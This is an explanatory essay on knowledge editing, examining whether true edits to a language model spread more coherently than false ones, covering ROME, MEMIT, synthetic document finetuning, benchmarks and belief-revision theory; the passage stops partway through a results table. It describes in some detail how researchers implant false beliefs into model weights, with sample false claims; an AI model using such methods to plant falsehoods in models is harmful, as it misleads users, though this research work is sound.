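# Do true edits to a language model spread more coherently than false ones?

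## How a fact is edited, and what a fair comparison of true and false edits needs

Knowledge editing, or model editing, is a set of techniques for changing a trained language model's answers about a particular fact. The model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during use. Some of that knowledge is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date. Retraining a large model to fix one fact would be very expensive, so an edit makes a small change to the weights that is meant to add one new claim and leave everything else the same.

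Researchers also use these techniques to insert false claims, mostly because false claims make it easier to test whether an edit worked. If the model gives the false answer afterwards, it probably got it from the edit. Few studies have directly addressed whether a true insertion changes the facts that depend on it more consistently than a false one does. If it did, that would be some evidence that the network contains a structured world model, a representation in which facts are linked so that changing one changes what depends on it. It is hard to tell from existing experiments, because in most of them the true and false edits also differ in several other ways.

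Researchers in this field use "belief" in a weak sense. A model believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle to the extent that it answers questions and reasons as if it were. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, take this sense from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attributed beliefs to raccoons because doing so helps predict their behavior. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, are unsure whether even this weak sense applies to language models. A model trained on text by many people may imitate many people's beliefs, which would make it unclear whose belief an edit changes.

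### How a model recalls a fact

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model predicts "Seattle". It computes this prediction rather than looking it up in a table of landmarks. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

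Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where in this stack the fact comes in. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with random noise on the tokens that name the subject. The probability of the original answer fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one internal vector at a time to its clean value. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs had a much larger effect than attention (up to 6.6 points against 1.6). They interpret these results to mean that middle-layer MLPs retrieve properties of the Space Needle as soon as the model has processed the name, and that attention in higher layers copies the information to the end of the sentence.

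Researchers who edit language models write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit is meant to replace the object, giving (Space Needle, is located in, Paris). In practice, as Hase and colleagues point out in their 2024 critique, the editor only picks a prompt that expresses the fact and adjusts the weights until the output changes from the old object to the new one. Researchers then have to measure whether anything beyond that prompt has changed.

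### Three ways to write in a new fact

The obvious way to edit a fact is to fine-tune the model on a statement of it. This continues the model's training on the sentence about Paris, adjusting the weights to make "Paris" more probable after the prompt. The version that Meng and colleagues use as a baseline changes only one layer and stops early; a variant also limits how much any one weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them, which takes fewer computing resources. The basic objective includes only the new sentence, so what happens to every other fact depends on how much the weights that store it overlap with the weights that changed.

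Locate-then-edit methods try to be surgical. They find the weights thought to store a fact and overwrite the association directly. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built on their tracing results. ROME treats one weight matrix W in a middle-layer MLP as a memory that takes in a key vector and returns a value vector. The key k\* stands for the subject: ROME averages the activations that "Space Needle" produces at that layer after a number of short random openings. The value v\* stands for the new property. ROME searches for a vector that, put in place of the MLP's output at that token, makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for disturbing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". It then replaces W with

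$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiply the new matrix by k\* and the denominator cancels, leaving exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is close to zero when k has little in common with k\*. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) lays out, and a matrix of that form has rank one, hence the name. A successor, MEMIT, handles thousands of facts at once, and AlphaEdit further restricts the update to directions that should leave the layer's response to a large body of reference text unchanged. Truth appears nowhere in the algebra. If ROME's true edits spread further than its false ones, the difference has to come from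 the search for v\*, which runs through the rest of the model, or from what the later layers do with the result.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on many generated documents that treat a claim as true, instead of making a precise edit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A second language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then specific ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. The experimenters put a short marker at the front of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages; without these two steps, the model brings up the new claim in answer to unrelated questions. They then train the model as in pretraining, using 40,000 synthetic documents of about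 500 tokens each for a single claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a similar method, with one pass through 10,000 documents per fact. Slocum and colleagues find that SDF implants claims far more deeply than AlphaEdit does. However, spread is harder to study with SDF because the initial description includes implications of the claim, so the documents may directly teach some of the consequences that researchers might later attribute to the model's own reasoning.

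### What the scores measure

The first score is success on the edited prompt: does the model now put the Space Needle in Paris? Some tests require "Paris" to be the most probable answer. CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues introduced along with ROME, asks only that "Paris" be more probable than "Seattle". The second score repeats the check on paraphrases of the prompt. Locality, the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged, is the third, and its hard cases are close neighbours. Other Seattle landmarks should stay in Seattle, and a clumsy edit moves them to Paris too. On 7,500 CounterFact records, GPT-2 XL scored as follows (percentage of cases):

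| Editing method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with capped changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain fine-tuning teaches the model the new fact but damages neighbouring facts. Limiting how much the weights can change protects most of those facts, but the model then often fails to produce the new fact when the prompt is reworded. ROME comes close to avoiding this trade-off.

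These numbers measure little of an edit's spread, the degree to which it changes the model's answers about facts that follow from it or that it makes more likely. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of moving the footballer Lionel Messi to a new team, which should also change the league he plays in and his country of residence. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) sets a higher standard. If an edit changes France's capital to Lyon, every related answer should come from a coherent world in which Lyon is the capital. ROME's design makes it almost certain to fall short of this standard. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" counts as a separate association from the same fact stated with the Space Needle as the subject, so changing both takes two edits.

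Spread scores reward an edited model for changing the answers that depend on the edited fact, and locality scores reward it for keeping the rest, but the two groups are harder to separate than the scores imply. In the 2021 paper, Hase and colleagues illustrate their measures with the edit "A viper is a vertebrate". It follows that a viper has a brain, so the model's answer about that should change too. They class "a viper is venomous" as neutral, meaning the edit should not affect it. Three years later, Hase and colleagues use nearly the same pair to argue the opposite: learning that an animal is a vertebrate should shift one's confidence that it is venomous, though nobody can say by how much. An edited model that changed its answer about venom would fail the 2021 test, but might be right by the later paper's reasoning.

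It is harder to decide what should follow from a false edit than from a true one. The consequences of a true claim can be looked up, but for a false claim somebody has to decide what the world would be like, and Hase and colleagues argue that there is often no fact of the matter. For example, no fact settles where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. A model can therefore lose marks on a false edit because the answer key is arbitrary. True edits can score too well. Their consequences are also true, so the model may have given the same answers before the edit, and a raw score after the edit would count them as spread. Only the change in score from before the edit to after it is informative.

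Even success on the edited prompt may not show that a model has absorbed the edit's meaning. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) edits models with a statement and then asks the negated question, or edits with the negated statement and asks the plain question. A model that had absorbed the meaning should rarely produce the edit's target in either case, yet the edited models often do. In such cases, the edit seems more like a learned association between a subject and a word than a belief. Equal success scores for true and false edits could mean only that both created this association.

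### Four kinds of edit

True and false edits include several kinds of cases, which differ in more than truth. A correction replaces a model's false belief with the true one, and a corruption replaces a true belief with a false one. A post-cutoff fact is a claim, true or false, about events after the model's training data ends.

| Kind of edit | New claim | What the model held before | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
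| Correction | True | A false answer | Germany's capital, from Frankfurt to Berlin |
| Corruption | False | The true answer | The Space Needle, from Seattle to Paris |
| True post-cutoff fact | True | Little either way | The Assad regime in Syria fell in December 2024 |
| False post-cutoff fact | False | Little either way | Assad's forces crushed the December 2024 uprising |

An edit's row depends on the model as well as the claim. In the CounterFact results above, unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases. A benchmark can label the edits in those cases as true-to-false even though they didn't replace a true belief in that model.

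If a study finds that corrections spread further than corruptions, truth might be the reason. But the two kinds of edit also differ in prior belief, the probability the model gave the new claim before the edit, so corrections might spread further because they had less to overcome. A model that wrongly names Frankfurt may well have Berlin as a close second, with a probability of, say, 0.2, while "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle might start at 0.0001. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) measures prior belief as the negative logarithm of this probability, which gives 1.6 for the correction and 9.2 for the corruption.

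A claim's prior probability matters even when truth is held fixed. Ge and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits, all of them false, in each of three models with each of four methods. In all twelve combinations, answers that were less probable before the edit tended to be less probable afterwards too. The correlations range from 0.06 to 0.64, so some are very weak, and the models (two sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-J) are old. Slocum and colleagues found something similar with SDF on a much larger model. Across 24 claims, most of them false, the model's prior probability for a claim accounts for roughly 60% of the variation in how well the edit took, on most of their measures.

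The bias may not always favour corrections, either. A popular misconception has a great deal of text supporting it, so correcting it could be harder than replacing an obscure truth with a falsehood. In 2021 Hase and colleagues found that fixing a model's wrong answers was harder than switching its answers to alternatives it already ranked highly. Earlier studies had chosen their targets from such alternatives.

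A third variable, separate from both truth and prior belief, is how well the new claim fits the model's other beliefs. Any particular town is an improbable birthplace for an unknown footballer, but few towns would contradict anything else the model believes. Moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, an edit in the counterfactual benchmark MQuAKE-CF, contradicts a lot. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, point out that this edit makes questions about the European football championship nonsensical. To estimate how entrenched such facts are, they counted Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and its original object. In MQuAKE-CF, 38% of the pairs share at least 1,000 articles, compared with 10% in CounterFact. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on edits to these heavily documented pairs, it answered only 17.86%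 of questions about related facts correctly. The experiment doesn't show that falsehood caused this low accuracy, because the edits were also improbable and contradicted a large body of connected knowledge.

### Pairing opposite outcomes

The standard benchmarks are little help with this comparison. Hase and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost all evaluations test how well a method turns true outputs into false ones. RippleEdits, from Cohen and colleagues, is a partial exception, since one of its three groups consists of real facts recently added to Wikidata, while the other two consist of fake facts. But the real facts are meant to fill gaps in an out-of-date model, and the fake ones mostly overwrite something it may already have learned, so truth is again confounded with prior belief.

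Post-cutoff facts, which Hase and colleagues suggest for testing updates, can avoid this problem. A researcher can take one event and write both a true and a false outcome, as with Assad in the table. The two can match in subject, date and level of detail, and neither appears in the training data. Slocum and colleagues have already implanted false outcomes of this kind, including the crushed Syrian uprising, a version of April 2025 in which President Trump dropped his tariff plan within days, and one in which Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 (in fact it joined that month). Running the true outcomes through the same pipeline, with as many documents spelling out as many consequences, would come much closer to isolating the effect of truth.

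Using events the model knows little about makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair, because a model can find one outcome likelier than the other without having read about either. Slocum and colleagues picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so they judged the false versions, in which the surprise never happened, more plausible in advance. The unedited model also often favoured the false version. True claims from such a set start at a disadvantage, so if they spread less well, that would not be evidence against an effect of truth. A fair comparison should measure the probability of both outcomes before the edit and use a set of events in which the true outcome is the expected one about half the time. Measuring these probabilities is awkward, because the unedited model declined to answer open questions about these events about half the time, and the edited model about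 a fifth of the time.

Invented events can at least separate falsehood from poor fit with what is already known. ParallelEvents, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, describes made-up elections, typhoons and football tournaments between 2030 and 2035. The events were checked by hand for consistency with one another and with what is already known about those years. Only 0.39% of the benchmark's subject-object pairs appear together in 1,000 or more Wikipedia articles. Its claims conflict with almost nothing, but they will have no true counterparts until the 2030s.

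Hase and colleagues also doubt whether recent news can stand in for the errors people most want to fix, which are often old and often repeated. They suggest planting an error in a model and then correcting it. The experimenter would then control how firmly the model held the false belief, though the result could depend heavily on how the error was planted.

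## Why true edits might spread better, and what each explanation predicts

The main reason to expect true edits to spread better than false ones is that a true claim fits most of what the model has already learned about its subject. Even after an experimenter plants a single error in a model, most of the related facts it has learned still support the truth. A false claim conflicts with those facts, so more of them would have to change to make the model consistent.

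In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine described human knowledge as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. In his view, statements are logically connected, so anyone who changes their mind about one has to reconsider others, but has a good deal of freedom in choosing which. Hase and colleagues cite a later version, the "web of beliefs", in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones, but any belief can be revised.

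### Four facts about the Space Needle

Bayesian probability can put a number on the conflict. Suppose a model considers only two locations for the Space Needle, Seattle and Paris, and holds four neighbouring facts: the tower opened for the 1962 World's Fair, it charges admission in dollars, its architects were American, and its signs are in English. Suppose each fact has a probability of 95% if the tower is in Seattle and 5% if it is in Paris, which makes it 19 times likelier in Seattle. (These percentages are only illustrative.) Finally, suppose the facts are conditionally independent: someone who already knew the city would learn nothing about one fact from the others. Bayes' theorem then gives

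$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Seattle}\mid N_1,\dots,N_4)}{P(\text{Paris}\mid N_1,\dots,N_4)}=\ln\frac{P(\text{Seattle})}{P(\text{Paris})}+\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ln\frac{P(N_i\mid\text{Seattle})}{P(N_i\mid\text{Paris})}$$

The sum on the right is 4 × ln 19, or about 11.8 nats, the unit of log-odds when the logarithm is natural. If the two cities started out equally likely, the four facts would make Seattle about 130,000 times as likely as Paris.

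An edit that moves the tower to Paris has to outweigh those 11.8 nats or change the neighbours. If all four facts stay intact, bringing the model to 95% confidence in Paris takes 14.7 nats, of which 11.8 cancel the neighbours and 2.9 raise the odds to 19 to 1. The edit can contribute less if the neighbours change too. If an admission price in euros is 19 times likelier in Paris, then switching the model from dollars to euros moves the balance by 5.9 nats, and switching all four facts in this way leaves a balance of 11.8 nats in favour of Paris. But each of those facts has its own neighbours. For example, if the edit moves the 1962 World's Fair to Paris, the model's account of what happened in Seattle that year also has to change.

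On this argument, a true edit should spread easily to related answers, since the model's other beliefs already support them, and it should disturb little else. It should also last, because most of what the model later learns about Seattle will support it. A false edit may affect only the edited prompt, because the rest of the model's knowledge conflicts with it. Or it may spread by replacing true neighbouring beliefs with false ones, which a locality test could count as damage.

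This argument is harder to apply to corrections. If a model combined its beliefs as in the formula, and believed all four facts, it would rarely put the Space Needle in Paris. To do so, it would need more than 11.8 nats of other evidence for Paris, and a correction would have to overcome the excess. More likely, a model that gets such a fact wrong has never combined these beliefs, and then it's unclear why an edit would make it start. The argument works best for true claims that are new to the model, such as post-cutoff facts, because the neighbours may favour the claim and nothing specific opposes it.

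The total also depends heavily on independence. If the alternative were "anywhere but Seattle", dollars and English would no longer count separately, since each would suggest some other American city. If the four facts were one fact in different words, they would contribute 2.9 nats instead of 11.8. Philosophers know this problem from an example that C. I. Lewis published in 1946. Several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story make it very probable, because they would be unlikely to agree on the same false story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out a proof that each witness must have some credibility for this to work. If no single report changes the probability of the story, independent reports together don't change it either. In the example above, each likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the total would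 be four times ln 1, which is zero.

### When the neighbours are misconceptions

In this arithmetic, an edit gains its advantage by agreeing with the model's neighbouring beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Suppose a model has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, along with four related myths: most of the brain stays silent in scans, injuries to most of it do no harm, geniuses use a larger share, and training can awaken the idle part. If each of the four is 19 times likelier when the 10% claim is true than when it is false, together they give that claim 11.8 nats of support. A correction has to outweigh these neighbours or change them, as the edit to Paris did. A new falsehood, such as the claim that some drug activates the unused 90%, would fit with them easily.

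So an experimenter who wants to predict how an edit will spread needs to know what the model already believes about related facts, because two models with different background beliefs could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same new fact. Hase and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on editing had taken a model's background beliefs into account when judging its behaviour after an edit.

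True claims might still have the advantage on average. Facts about a single world can't contradict one another, whereas independent errors often do. But the errors in a model's training text are often copies of each other, which makes them more like witnesses who have agreed on a story beforehand. (It is a further hypothesis that training favours truths because consistent claims are easier to compress.)

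Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, even when the sources are independent and fairly reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of three-claim sets in which the set more likely to be true depends on how reliable the sources are. Whichever set a coherence measure ranks higher, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Still, in Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was more likely to be true in most cases, for almost every established measure.

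How often truth and agreement coincide inside language models is something researchers can test without editing anything. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label answers as true or false without showing it any correct labels. Their algorithm starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

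$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal P(D)-\mathcal I(D)$$

Here 𝒫 measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, ℐ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled true, and α sets the balance between them. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the resulting labels worked as well as the correct ones for fine-tuning Llama 3 70B. If the misconceptions had predicted each other better than the true claims did, the search should have labelled them true instead. This is decent evidence that true claims are more closely connected to each other in a large model, at least when compared with those misconceptions, although it helped that the prompt was specifically about whether each claim was true. With the smaller 8B model, the method's labels worked somewhat less well than the correct ones.

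*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) provides similar evidence. A model with only 0.6 billion weights scored solutions written by the much stronger GPT-5. When it rated solutions individually, it was misled by deceptive ones. When the scores instead compared the joint probability of several solutions with the probability of each alone, honest solutions scored higher. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) turns the idea into a training method. The model generates statements related to a starting claim, estimates how likely each is to be true, and looks for the most probable combination that respects the logical relations between them. For example, the combination can't include both the claim that Emperor Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan and the claim that he was the last Japanese emperor.

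But truth isn't always the most prominent pattern. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind on political statements labeled for both accuracy and political stance. Most of the methods sorted the statements by stance even when the prompt was about accuracy. One of these methods, contrast-consistent search, looks in a model's activations for a feature that gives a claim and its denial confident, opposite scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can meet its consistency conditions. If edits spread along whatever pattern is most prominent, a false claim that suits one political side could spread through that side's other claims as easily as a true claim spreads through other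 true claims.

### Plausibility, word association and many authors

The simplest rival explanation is that only the claim's own prior probability matters. This is hard to separate from the coherence argument, because a claim's prior probability already reflects how well related claims support it. The plausibility effect that Slocum and colleagues found with SDF is compatible with both explanations. A cleaner test would use two false claims with the same low prior probability, such as a wrong birthplace for an unknown footballer and a new continent for the United Kingdom. The two should spread equally well if only prior probability matters, but the footballer's birthplace should spread further if agreement with other beliefs matters too.

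Another possibility is that edits spread through words that tend to occur together. "Berlin" appears in a lot of text about German government, so correcting Germany's capital to Berlin would seem to spread well even in a model with no understanding of what a capital is. (A related proposal, that an edit affects facts whose gradients resemble its own, doesn't involve truth either.) Australia's capital could test this, because Sydney is a false answer but probably has stronger associations with the country than Canberra does. Word association predicts that an edit to Sydney should spread well, whereas in a model that linked its facts properly, Sydney would conflict with other facts about the Australian parliament.

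The negation tests in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* also distinguish the two explanations, and they support word association, at least for locate-then-edit methods. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT produced the edit's target in 93.4% of cases when neither the edit nor the question contained a negation, and in 84.9% when both did. When only one contained a negation, the target was the wrong answer, but the model still produced it in 72.2% to 74.4% of cases.

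Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, doubts that a model has a single set of beliefs. He illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with a single author and ten propositions, and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fit the first type of author, 33% fit the second, and 36% fit only the third. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, 89% of the propositions it wrote matched that type.

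The network had learned a contradictory encyclopedia, but it could still keep to one author's view within an article. Andreas argues that when a model is trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs, the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates, and the model as a whole need not hold a belief about any proposition. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits may fail to carry over between contexts because different contexts lead the model to imitate different people.

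This view can explain a gap between true and false edits without any links between particular facts. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful writers share features from which a model learns a general "truthful persona". In its experiments, fine-tuning a model on a set of facts made it more truthful on topics outside the set. A batch of true edits might therefore improve answers on every topic by strengthening this persona, and a batch of false edits might make them worse. Coherence predicts that the improvement should be greatest close to the edited fact and fade with distance, while a change of persona should affect remote topics about as much as nearby ones.

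| Explanation | Spread | Stability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other beliefs | Further for claims that fit, true or false | Claims that fit should last; others tend to revert | Claims that don't fit distort their neighbours |
| Prior plausibility alone | Equal for equally probable claims | Improbable claims fade sooner | Improbable claims need larger weight changes and disturb more |
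| Word association | Along words that occur together, even under negation | Familiar word pairings return | The new object turns up wherever the subject appears |
| Many simulated authors | Within contexts that suggest the same kind of author | Varies with the apparent author | True edits may improve unrelated answers, false ones worsen them |

Further training may bring a model closer to having beliefs of its own. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a belief is a state whose function is to be true. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, and that text contains contradictions, so contradictory answers from a purely pretrained model are not a failure. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers gives the model's internal states the function of being true, and they then ought to be coherent.

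To extend this demand to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim as the probability that it agrees when asked, divided by the probability that it either agrees or disagrees. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.2 has a credence of 0.75. The philosopher James Joyce argued that credences should follow the rules of probability if the aim is truth. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, which is incoherent because the two add up to 1.3. Their squared distance from the truth (1 for whichever is true and 0 for the other) is 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, are closer to the truth in both cases, with squared distances of 0.405 and 0.605.

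Hofweber and colleagues note that an edit is not a rational change of mind, because somebody else alters the weights, but they think the demand for coherence still applies to the model afterwards. It is therefore worth running the same edits on a base model and its fine-tuned version. If training for truthfulness is what links a model's beliefs, the gap between claims that fit those beliefs and claims that don't should be wider in the fine-tuned version.

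But requiring a model to be coherent doesn't explain how it would become so. Hase and colleagues note that pretraining uses a fixed body of text and human feedback uses a fixed set of judgements, so neither teaches a model to revise its beliefs when the world changes. They see no obvious reason why a few training steps on one sentence about Beyoncé's latest album should make a model update its beliefs rationally. They do mention one hopeful result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that models sometimes learned more during fine-tuning from sources that had proved informative.

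### Why the consequences of a false edit are often unsettled

All these predictions about spread assume that somebody knows which answers ought to change. For false edits this is often doubtful, and the theory of belief revision helps to explain why. Its standard version, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything they imply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, revising K by a new claim p takes two steps:

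$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The person first gives up just enough beliefs that K no longer implies the opposite of p, then adds p and whatever follows from it.

Hase and colleagues use the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Someone who believes that Obama is American and Trudeau is Canadian has to give up at least one of these beliefs, and neither loss is obviously smaller. AGM allows a compromise in which the person keeps only the belief that Obama is American or Trudeau is Canadian. Adding the new claim then implies that the two men are either both American or both Canadian. Hase and colleagues also allow for the possibility that both are from a third country. Grading a model on whether it answers that Trudeau is now American would therefore test it on an arbitrary choice.

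There are ways to choose, but each needs a ranking to be supplied. AGM can rank beliefs by entrenchment, so that a person gives up the ones with the least explanatory power first and keeps laws of nature over single facts. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to our own. Hase and colleagues think Lewis's approach works well for some suppositions, but that for others it isn't clear which world is more similar. For core beliefs, it may be hard to think of any plausible world. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, we would have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

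Missing context makes this harder. Editing datasets typically pair an input such as "The Space Needle is in" with an output such as "London", and give no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard this would want to know whether the tower had moved, London had a second one, or the speaker was mistaken, because each explanation has different consequences. The source also matters. Hase and colleagues observe that developers want a model to accept their edits but resist false claims from untrustworthy users, and that editing benchmarks don't specify which situation they test.

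A true edit comes with no more context than a false one, but its answer key can be right even when the model cannot work out the answers from the edit alone. True edits could therefore score better even if the model handles both kinds the same way.

AGM gives truth no special role. If K doesn't imply that a new claim is false, revision adds the claim and removes nothing, and this applies to both true and false claims about an event the person has never heard of. So under AGM, true and false edits about matched post-cutoff facts should spread equally coherently unless one outcome conflicts with what the model already holds. AGM also requires the person to believe the new claim after revision, a condition called Success. Critics object that a reasonable person might find some claims too implausible to ever accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Locate-then-edit methods optimize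 for Success on one prompt without carrying out the rest of the revision.

### What an asymmetry would say about a world model

If true edits spread further than false ones matched for prior probability, word association and amount of training text, that would be evidence that the effect of a new claim depends on the model's other beliefs. In the Space Needle example, a follow-up study could first edit four neighbouring facts to favour Paris. It should then be easy to move the tower to Paris and hard to move it back to Seattle. If true edits still kept their advantage, agreement with those neighbouring facts couldn't explain it.

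Even a clear result of this kind wouldn't show that the model represents the world accurately. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model might predict its training text best by representing the world in a simpler but inaccurate way. Such a model's beliefs could be tightly linked even if many of them were false.

A model with an excellent world model might also show no asymmetry. If an edit changed the underlying belief, and the model could work out what follows from any supposition, it would trace the consequences of a Space Needle in Paris as readily as one in Seattle. If true and false edits spread equally widely, that would be better evidence of structure than a gap in favour of truth. If they spread equally poorly, the result is much harder to interpret, because Hase and colleagues list at least three possible causes: the editing method, the model's ability to keep its beliefs consistent,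 and the possibility that it is modelling its training text instead of trying to be consistent.

The editing method is a plausible reason that some edits fail to spread. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests ROME on questions such as which country contains the world's tallest building. A model has to identify the building and then recall where it is. ROME changes the stored fact at one layer, and if the model takes the second step at a later layer, it may miss the change even though its facts are linked. The experimenters also tried writing the same fact into several layers, but stopped at six because the model was by then clearly failing on measures of general language ability.

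Slocum and colleagues found a similar contrast between methods. In one of their tests, the model estimates a quantity that would be different if the inserted claim were true. Models used the claim in this kind of indirect reasoning when it was in their prompt or when they had been trained on synthetic documents, but not when it had been inserted by a locate-then-edit method. Prompting doesn't change any weights, so the models must already have been able to reason from the claim. This doesn't prove that a model's stored facts are linked in the same way, because the prompt is available at every layer, whereas a fact written into a few matrices is available only where those matrices are used.

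## Correcting a wrong answer against replacing a right one

An edit has to change the answer to the edited question before it can spread. If true claims have an advantage, it might show up first at this step, with corrections succeeding more often than corruptions. The earliest evidence suggests that corruptions succeed more often.

### Where the new answers came from

In 2021 Hase and colleagues edited models with only about 100 million weights. One model judged whether claims from the datasets FEVER and LeapOfThought were true or false, and another wrote short answers to factual queries, including questions from the dataset zsRE. On zsRE, 97.41% of edits succeeded when the new answer came from the model's own list of likely outputs, and 94.46% succeeded when the new answer corrected the model's mistake. The failure rate was more than twice as high for corrections, at 5.54% compared with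 2.59%.

The list of likely outputs comes from beam search, a procedure that builds several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the most probable. Earlier studies took their targets from the runners-up, so they tested edits to answers each model had already come close to giving. Suppose a model gives Frankfurt a probability of 0.5 as Germany's capital, Bonn 0.3 and Berlin 0.01. To overtake Frankfurt, Bonn's log-probability has to rise by ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.5 nats, relative to Frankfurt's, while Berlin's has to rise by about 3.9. Berlin is harder to insert even though it is true, and an editing method tested only on targets like Bonn would look better than it was.

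The zsRE comparison shows that answers the model already ranks highly are easier to insert than correct answers it missed. We would expect the same result if truth made no difference. Hase and colleagues summarized this in 2024 as a finding that injecting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistaken beliefs, but the comparison does not support a claim that strong. The two sets of edits differ in how the experimenters picked the new answer, and a highly ranked alternative is not always false, since the model's second answer may well be right when its first is wrong.

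The same 2021 study includes a second result that seems to conflict with its finding that wrong answers were harder to fix on purpose. Hase and colleagues edited the model to reverse its verdict on one claim, then checked which other verdicts changed. They drew the results as "belief graphs", in which each node is a claim and arrows run from the edited claim to the claims whose verdicts changed. The verdicts that changed most often as a side effect were ones the model had already got wrong.

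The difference in format probably explains this. A claim in the graphs has only two possible verdicts, so changing a wrong verdict makes it right. If the model was unsure, the right verdict may have started just below 50%. An open question such as "What is the capital of Germany?" has thousands of possible answers, so the right one can start far down the list even if the model holds its wrong belief weakly.

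Experiments on models this small can show that the choice of target changes the measured success rate, because that flaw is in the test and doesn't depend on the model's abilities. They are much weaker evidence about how beliefs are connected in a model a hundred or a thousand times larger. The arrows in a belief graph also don't have to follow logic. If changing claim A changes B, and changing B changes C, then changing A should change C too, but in these graphs it often didn't. Some of the arrows may only mean that two claims depend on overlapping weights.

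### Edits to errors the model really makes

A test of correction has to start from errors, which many benchmarks never check for. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, gave Llama 2 7B three common editing benchmarks before and after editing it. These are its accuracy scores, in percent:

| Method | Recent Wikidata facts | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
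| Before editing | 47.40 | 37.49 | 61.35 |
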